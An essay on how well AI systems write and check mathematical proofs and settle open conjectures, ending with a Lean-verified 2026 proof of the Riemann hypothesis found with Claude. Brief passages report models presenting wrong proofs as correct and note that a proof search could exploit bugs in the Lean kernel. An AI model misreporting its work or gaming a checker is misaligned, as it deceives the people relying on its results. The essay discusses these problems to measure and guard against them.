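Models rarely report their own failures. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), people graded more than 5,000 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong solutions included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3. Four of the models also judged proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own. The gap was largest for o3, which judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85–88% of the other models' proofs.

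A model that writes proofs well won't necessarily check them well. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a test in which four leading models checked 50 long logic proofs, nine with a planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, though it was the weakest of the four at completing proofs. It judged only 69% of the 50 proofs correctly, less than the 82% it would have scored by calling every proof correct.

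Penalties for wrong answers give a system a reason to leave problems blank. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are unpublished, introduced negative scores for its October round. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, left five of the ten problems blank and got three of the other five right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven right, and the best system got nine. Siege gave up possible points on the blank problems, but we can't tell whether that was the right choice without seeing what it would have submitted.

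### Voting and checking named errors

Taking the majority of several verdicts from a model helps a little. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, a vote among five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy as a judge from 89.3% to 90.8%, about the rate at which two human graders agreed. Voting removes random slips but not the model's consistent mistakes. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two hard Olympiad problems, all of them seriously flawed. Neither a vote among five verdicts nor giving the model the correct solution fixed this.

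This error rate matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and 7 in 48 of the wrong ones. If 10 out of 100 proofs are correct, it accepts those 10 and about 13 wrong ones, so most of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

Repeated answers can also agree for reasons other than being correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, with 89% matching on average for each question, but it was no more accurate than a smaller model.

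Comparing proofs with each other works better than grading them one at a time. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. A proof chosen at random was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by individual verdicts or scores raised this to 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Each comparison requires only a judgment about which of two proofs is better, not a calibrated number.

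Another approach is to ask about one possible error at a time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage checker called OSVerify. The first stage splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes errors in each. The second takes one proposed error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. Those are different tasks, so a fairer comparison is the share of invalid proofs that each method catches while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

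| Method | Putnam competition problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole proofs | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained second stage | 90% | 62% |

Training helped much more on the competition problems than on the research-level ones, which were not part of the training. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one.

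### Training a model to assess its own proofs

Training can also make a model more honest about its own proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They changed the training reward to

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A worthless proof that the model calls correct scores 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws scores 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

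After training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of a set of Olympiad-level problems and graded them itself. The proofs it rated highest scored well above its average, according to the separate checker. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept revising the proofs until one passed 64 checks or the budget ran out. Human experts gave the resulting proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 of 120 points. This training improved the model's grading of proofs it had already written, but did not teach it to forecast its success on a problem it had yet to try, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had to do.

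Strict checking also seems to work on open problems. In *QED* (2026), an AI checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with it on all 17. With only 17 acceptances, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as about 16%, and the figures don't show how many correct proofs the checker rejected.

The ProofCouncil system, which later had the best score in First Proof's October round, attempted open problems that were mostly supplied by mathematicians. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the mathematicians had reviewed 21 of its outputs and judged five to be complete solutions. They found no false proofs among those presented as solutions to the stated problem. In two cases, however, the system misread the question and correctly solved an easier one.

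## Random samples of open conjectures: how often language models settle them

The 10.3% success rate on 87 geometric conjectures applies to problems that a model had selected as ones it could probably solve. To estimate a base rate for conjectures in general, researchers would need to choose problems without regard to whether a model could solve them, and count every failure.

### The missing denominator

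AI companies' announcements don't show how often their models settle open conjectures. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had refuted a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems but didn't say how many. If this was the only success, the rate would be 5% for a collection of 20 problems and under 0.2% for a collection of 600. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Terence Tao had made the same complaint in a lecture, adding that such reports often leave out the cost and the amount of human help.

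A random sample includes the conjectures a model fails to settle as well as those it settles. With 200 conjectures, the success rate in the sample will usually be within 7 percentage points of the rate for the whole collection they came from, but it may be far from the rate for other collections.

### OpenConjecture

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled conjectures from OpenConjecture, a dataset they built from recent mathematics preprints. Language models first removed statements that were not open, such as those proved in the same preprint, which left 1,924 conjectures. Jenne and colleagues then drew 200 preprints at random and one conjecture from each, so a preprint with ten conjectures counted no more than a preprint with one.

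Three OpenAI models worked on the sample in turn. The first, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the whole paper and could search the web. It had to return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts, and had no web access. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass.

| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
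|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| **All** | **200** | **70** | **55** | **75** |

The models proposed solutions to 62.5% of the conjectures. A new copy of the same model then reviewed each solution, and about 105 (84%) passed. No expert checked them, and a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the solver. Jenne and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as rates of newly solved problems. Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that people had already settled in later preprints, though for three of those the model gave an independent argument.

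### Standard examples and missing hypotheses

Language models also classified the counterexamples that passed review. They judged about 60% of those from the first two passes to be "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would try them first. The rest were standard constructions built from such examples. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples required a less obvious choice.

One reason published conjectures can fail so easily is that their authors may never have tried hard to settle them. Another is that the wording may omit a condition. For example, someone who conjectures that the sum of two primes is always even probably means odd primes, so the counterexample 2 + 3 = 5 refutes the conjecture as written but not the intended claim. In the first two passes, the reviewing models thought that a significant portion of the counterexamples were cases the authors had plausibly meant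 to exclude. These included the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single vertex, which the solver itself labelled a "literal counterexample". The models had instructions to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended.

When Jenne and colleagues compiled the dataset, a language model scored each conjecture on how viable a near-term solution was. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures the solvers later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap so much that the scores would be a weak guide to which conjecture to try. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's odds on its own success likewise carry only a little information about the ranking.

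Failed attempts that proved more partial results were no more likely to lead to success in the next pass. A typical failed attempt proved between five and eight lemmas or other results, and Jenne and colleagues write that a reader gets the impression that a solution was almost reached. Some of the partial work was still useful, since seven of the 11 third-pass proofs built on it.

### OEIS Open

Formal proofs remove doubt about whether a solution is correct. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a team using Google's Gemini had already translated into Lean. For each conjecture, a model had to prove either the statement or its negation.

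These conjectures are not a random sample of the encyclopedia. Gemini selected 500 out of 2,649, looking for problems that were interesting but not famous and good candidates for automated proving. The success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for all the encyclopedia's open conjectures. Eight of the 500 were unusable for technical reasons.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier system that combined language models with AlphaProof in an elaborate search, had settled 44 (9%). Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100 with the limit raised to $200. As an estimate for the full set, that result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share settled by roughly 10 points.

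Access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't raise the scores, and neither did a more complex agent that could delegate work and keep notes. The papers may have contained little relevant material, because 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references.

Some of the refuted conjectures hold in a great many cases before they fail. In 2013 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the conjectures in the collection, made one about the numbers 2ᵏ − k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. He conjectured that for every n, fewer than 2(pₙ − 1) of these numbers, starting from the first, are enough to produce every possible remainder on division by n, where pₙ is the nth prime. This fails at n = 550,172, where at least 17,135,927 numbers are needed and the conjectured bound is at most 17,135,926.

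A formal proof can also settle the wrong statement. One conjecture in the collection is that a certain sequence is a shifted copy of another, which appears in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate, and the kernel accepted it. Adamczewski did not check the translations and expects some to be faulty, although people who reviewed the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus had settled found no such errors.

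### From 700 Erdős problems to two new solutions

Mathematician Thomas Bloom's website Erdős Problems collects more than 1,100 questions that Erdős posed or popularised. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team used Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, to try all 700 that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the solutions.

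| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 | 30.3% |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

The other 50 technically correct solutions answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. Most often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the site's definitions. Some problem statements were themselves faulty. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a paper by Erdős, but the wording in that paper was wrong.

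Eight of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of them there and rediscovered the other three. A 1981 paper had answered one problem in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently did not know they had solved an Erdős problem. The experts spent the most time searching for earlier solutions and checking the intended meaning of the problems, which cut the number of new solutions from nine to five. They thought none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

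Expert checking could greatly change the share of OpenConjecture problems counted as settled. People graded 200 Gemini solutions and found 6.5% correct for the intended problem. If the same share of OpenConjecture's 105 reviewed solutions were correct, the models would have settled about seven conjectures, or 3.5% of the sample. If all 105 were correct, the figure would be 52.5%. The 3.5% estimate is probably too low, because the newer models are much stronger than the one behind Aletheia.

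A later test used harder problems. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures from his site for their interest and difficulty, and the models had to settle them in Lean with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. All its attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing.

### Gowers on what models do well

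Of the famous conjectures that language models had settled by August 2026, most were disproved with counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, doubts that this is because the models have a special talent for disproof. The logical form of a statement doesn't determine whether proving it counts as finding an example. Vinogradov's theorem can be stated as the existence of a number beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes, but nobody would call its proof the discovery of an example.

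Gowers's explanation is that models have broad mathematical knowledge and can make many failed attempts. They should therefore do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, none especially new, until one works. Some counterexamples can be found this way, by testing standard examples or by choosing an object at random and showing that it probably has the required property. Other methods, such as guessing an example, working out why it fails and improving the guess, require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers calls "nose". When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reduced a question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five reductions without obvious progress.

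OpenConjecture's results partly support him. In the first two passes, counterexamples outnumbered proofs 64 to 44, and the counterexamples that passed review were all standard examples or constructions. But the third pass, which used the strongest model, produced 11 proofs and six counterexamples. Of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions to Bloom's hard problems, three were proofs and two were disproofs.

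Gowers also points out that an object counts as a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. One of OpenAI's results in August was the first known group that is not *sofic*. Roughly, a group is sofic if finite permutations can approximate it. Gowers doubts that many experts had strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so he would call this group an example rather than a counterexample. People had long tried to prove two other conjectures that were refuted in 2026.

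### The unit distance conjecture

The conjecture that OpenAI's model refuted in May concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more pairs than this, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs is less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements that break this bound, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs can reach n^1.014 for arbitrarily large n.

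Belief in the conjecture was widespread. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Noga Alon describes it as the common belief. Gowers says that his own probability of its being false was quite low, and that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. There were three main pieces of evidence:

- Nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's grid since 1946.
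- The conjecture implies another one, about how many different distances n points must have, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved that one.
- If distance in the plane is measured in other ways, the corresponding statement holds for "most" of them.

The long failure to beat the grid was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looked, because most people had probably been trying to prove it, as Bloom points out. Suppose the conjecture had a 0.8 probability of being true before anyone looked for a better arrangement. If a false conjecture had only a 10% chance of surviving 80 years of searching, the conjecture's survival raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.98. If few people searched and the chance of survival was 80%, the probability rises only to 0.83. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the right group of experts could have found a counterexample with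 about as much work as they put into studying the model's solution, but that they had no particular reason to look.

The third piece of evidence relied on a misleading comparison. Ordinary distance is unusual because its formula, x² + y², is closely tied to the arithmetic of whole numbers and their extensions. Erdős's grid uses that connection, and the counterexample also uses it, but with much more complicated number systems.

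One refutation doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map multiplies areas near every point by the same factor, 1, and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture said that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever this local factor (the Jacobian determinant) is a constant other than 0. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three variables, found with Claude Fable 5. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in any larger number of variables, but the result doesn't settle the two-variable case.

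There is less evidence that experts firmly believed this conjecture. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* describes it as something people had been trying to prove, but mathematicians sometimes try to prove things they doubt. The evidence for it came mainly from special cases. Stuart Wang had proved it for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables, and T. T. Moh had proved it in two variables up to degree 100. Neither result gave much evidence about polynomials of higher degree in three variables. The counterexample was hard to find, although it could be checked quickly.

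### Choosing a comparison class

Someone who wants the resolution probability of a new conjecture could start from any of these rates.

| Comparison class | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random conjectures from recent papers, solutions that passed model review | 105 of 200 | 52.5% |
| Random subset of OEIS Open, $200 each | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| All of OEIS Open, $50 each | 147 of 492 | 30% |
| Geometric conjectures that a model expected to settle | 9 of 87 | 10.3% |
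| Hard Erdős problems, $300 each | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| Open Erdős problems in 2025, correct for the intended problem | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |

The rows also differ in the models, the budgets and the definition of success. Comparing the same two models across two rows removes most of these differences. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the OEIS subset and GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43%. With $300 per conjecture, neither model settled any of the 68 hard Erdős problems, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on such problems were above about 4%. The gap in success rates must come mostly from the problems.

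A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that one of these models will settle a conjecture is therefore 44% for a little-studied conjecture about a sequence of whole numbers and 3% for one that specialists have worked on for decades. If either description is equally likely to fit, the estimate is about 23%. Conjectures that remain after failed attempts are also harder as a group. In OpenConjecture, the share of conjectures with a proposed solution fell from 41% in the first pass to 22% in the second and 18% in the third.

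The probability that a conjecture is true also depends on the class. Of the 125 OpenConjecture statements with a proposed solution, 55 (44%) have a proposed proof and 70 have a proposed counterexample. Suppose half of the counterexamples only exploited the wording. Excluding those 35 conjectures leaves 55 proofs and 35 genuine refutations, which raises the share of true statements to 61%. Both percentages leave out the 75 unresolved conjectures. Even if every proposed solution is correct, the share of true statements in the whole sample, as worded, could be between 27.5% and 65%.

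## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked by machine, not yet explained

By November 2026, language models had settled several famous open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who presented the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Within about a day, other people had confirmed by computer that the proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

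### The evidence before the proof

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one line, called the critical line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling this "very probable". Riemann briefly tried to prove it a few times, then set the question aside.

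The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Aaronson uses a random model of the primes like Cramér's to restate the hypothesis as the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by at most about √n, ignoring a slowly growing factor. For n = 10 billion, √n is 100,000. The model predicts about 455,055,600 primes and there are 455,052,511, a difference of about 3,100. In the model, chance would typically produce a difference of about 21,000.

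David Platt and Tim Trudgian had also checked the zeros directly by computer, publishing a calculation in 2021 which showed that the first 12 trillion or so all lie on the line. But a related conjecture shows that such checks can mislead. It concerns a running total in which each whole number counts as 0 if a square greater than 1 divides it, and otherwise as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the size of this total up to n stays below n^(1/2 + ε), for any ε above 0, once n is large enough. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that it never exceeds √n. This stronger claim held in every case anyone computed, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false.

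A random model gives the right answer to both questions. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, the total would stay within the weaker bound with probability 1, but it would eventually exceed √n.

### Forecasts of a proof

Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and Gowers had given it at least a 90% chance of being true. Forecasters were much less confident that a proof would come soon. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

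Terence Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI and would take more than current systems, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March he had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Progress on related questions didn't make a proof look close. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to raise the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from just over 5/12 to just over 2/3, which still allowed infinitely many zeros off the line. Anthropic said that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, and Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

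Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that it should have treated the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

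A single outcome can't measure calibration, but it can help choose between two forecasts. Someone who had given 10% for the same 40 days would have assigned the actual outcome 200 times as much probability as Claude did. For a person who shared Gowers's view, the proof raised the probability that the hypothesis was true by at most 10 percentage points, while it raised the forecasters' probability of a solution from 10% to 100%.

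According to a report Mowshowitz quotes, the market odds that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose afterward from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. He thinks the new figure is an overreaction but the old one was too low.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, with almost no comments. According to the note, Claude's attempts at readable text ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later Alpöge wrote on X that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he had deliberately made the text long, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that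 most of it was probably unnecessary.

The archive also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It doesn't prove the hypothesis for other functions, though people often use the same name for those versions. The proof of the record elliptic curve's exact rank, for example, still assumes one of the unproved versions.

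According to the note, the argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a root repeated ten times at each point to be counted, there can be at most 100 such points.

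Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge instead used a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

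He made a substantial contribution by deciding to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and finding the right situation in which to apply them. He writes that Claude far outpaced him after that. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

### The four checks

Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted on November 21, answers all four.

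1. **Does the formal statement match the intended one?** Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of further definitions.
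2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled the archive and got the same exported proof. This rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects.
3. **Does it prove the stated theorem?** A file can redefine a term so that a famous name refers to something easier. The communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
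4. **Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?** Lean's own kernel and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The export contains no program that could interfere with the checking.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports separate checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. An independently written kernel, nanoda, also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

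Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a few long runs were still unfinished on the morning of November 22. No check had rejected the proof. Maier also describes a test of whether the formal statement has the right meaning. Combined with earlier Lean work, the proof yields Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040 the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n × ln ln n. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the hypothesis, so a formal statement with the wrong meaning would probably not have led to it.

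Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code and documented many of the checks, put the chance of anything being wrong at approximately zero. An error would now require either a misreading of a well-studied statement or faults that made several separate programs accept the same false proof.

### OpenAI's 377 results

OpenAI's results of October 6 were checked much less thoroughly. Quanta Magazine counts 377 of them and says that almost all came from a simple prompt. They include two proofs of a *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker statement that no zeros lie near the edges of the strip where they can occur. Aaronson reports that AI had shown that every nontrivial zero is within 3/8 of the critical line. This limits the error in the count of primes up to n to about n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

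Williams puts the release at 706 significant results, while Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. By November 12, nobody had asked all four of Buzzard's questions about many of the other papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

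OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Aaronson says of AI results in general that none with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction. That record is encouraging, but OpenAI's three retractions add little to it, because if they all came from one mistake, that mistake had a 55% chance of falling among papers without Lean code even if the code made no difference.

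A valid Lean proof can also leave the accompanying paper unchecked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. A mistake in the written argument could go undetected even though the theorem is true. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument, but anyone who writes one will face it.

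### Explaining the proof

Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready on November 21 and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. It covers only the zeta function. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so the guide doesn't contain a proof of the inequality.

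ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra often overrated its chances when it had reduced a geometric conjecture to a statement it couldn't prove. Rubinstein is in a better position because he can look for the missing arguments in a complete Lean proof. But the kernel has checked Alpöge's code, not the guide, so a translation error could make one of the thirteen hypotheses false.

Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting anything the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools that argument needs, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked.

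Rewriting the proof shortened it far more. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, although deleting unused code couldn't show this.

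Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same ratio of code to text as in the original and using Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead would give about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the original text was so padded.

Besides the shortest version, Sernau's group released a longer one meant for readers, with about 300,000 lines, a clearer structure, explanations and a guide to the files. Wang and colleagues' prover showed a similar conflict between brevity and readability on a small scale, when it learned to write proofs with fewer tactics by packing more into each one.

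Zador, a neuroscientist, sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five included the Riemann proof, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, about 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. These figures are rough because Zador's program sorted whole files by their names and the names of the results inside. The makers of the treemap tested a similar automatic classifier, which agreed with a language model's classifications only about half the time.

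The map gives some support to one part of Tao's March prediction, since the proof may contain the new connection he expected. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof used the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of work linking number theory to symmetry. He ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day.

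Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

### Whether guided search makes proofs harder to verify

A prover's estimates affect which steps it tries, but the kernel doesn't use them, so they can't make a given proof harder to check for correctness.

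It can affect how long the proof is, and longer proofs take more time and memory to check. The original archive took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while Sernau's short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary one. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. Even so, these demands are small compared with the years that people might need to read such a proof.

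If a search counts any proof the checker accepts as a success, it can succeed by exploiting a bug in the checker. Lean's developers have fixed a bug that let the kernel accept invalid proofs, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit any that remain. Checking proofs with several independent kernels therefore matters more as searches get better at finding proofs that a checker accepts.

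The archive is huge and nearly uncommented, as one would expect from a search rewarded only for acceptance, because that reward doesn't favor readable proofs. But this isn't good evidence that heuristic estimates made the proof hard to read. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how Claude chose its steps, or whether numerical estimates played any part. An expert steered the work, and he has said that he wasn't trying to keep the written version short.

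The rewrite is more informative, because the same company, with a new goal, used Claude to produce both a much shorter proof and a better documented one within days. theHigherGeometer quotes a blogger who says that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, but that a colleague asked Claude for a better version of one and got it. In both cases, what people asked for seems to have mattered more than how the proof was found, though neither is a controlled comparison.

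A readable proof can also be harder to verify than an unreadable one. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. The draft had no formal version, so a reader had to judge every step.

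Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters that a correct proof is unexplained. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. A correct proof is enough for that. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for primes that never fails if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. The Lean proof establishes that the test is always right, whether or not anyone understands why.

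Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view that the real aim was always human understanding, and that proofs were a proxy for it and lose their value as a proxy when they come without it. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, likewise argues that solving problems was a good proxy for the long-term goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but no longer is. In a September post, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-made solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances.

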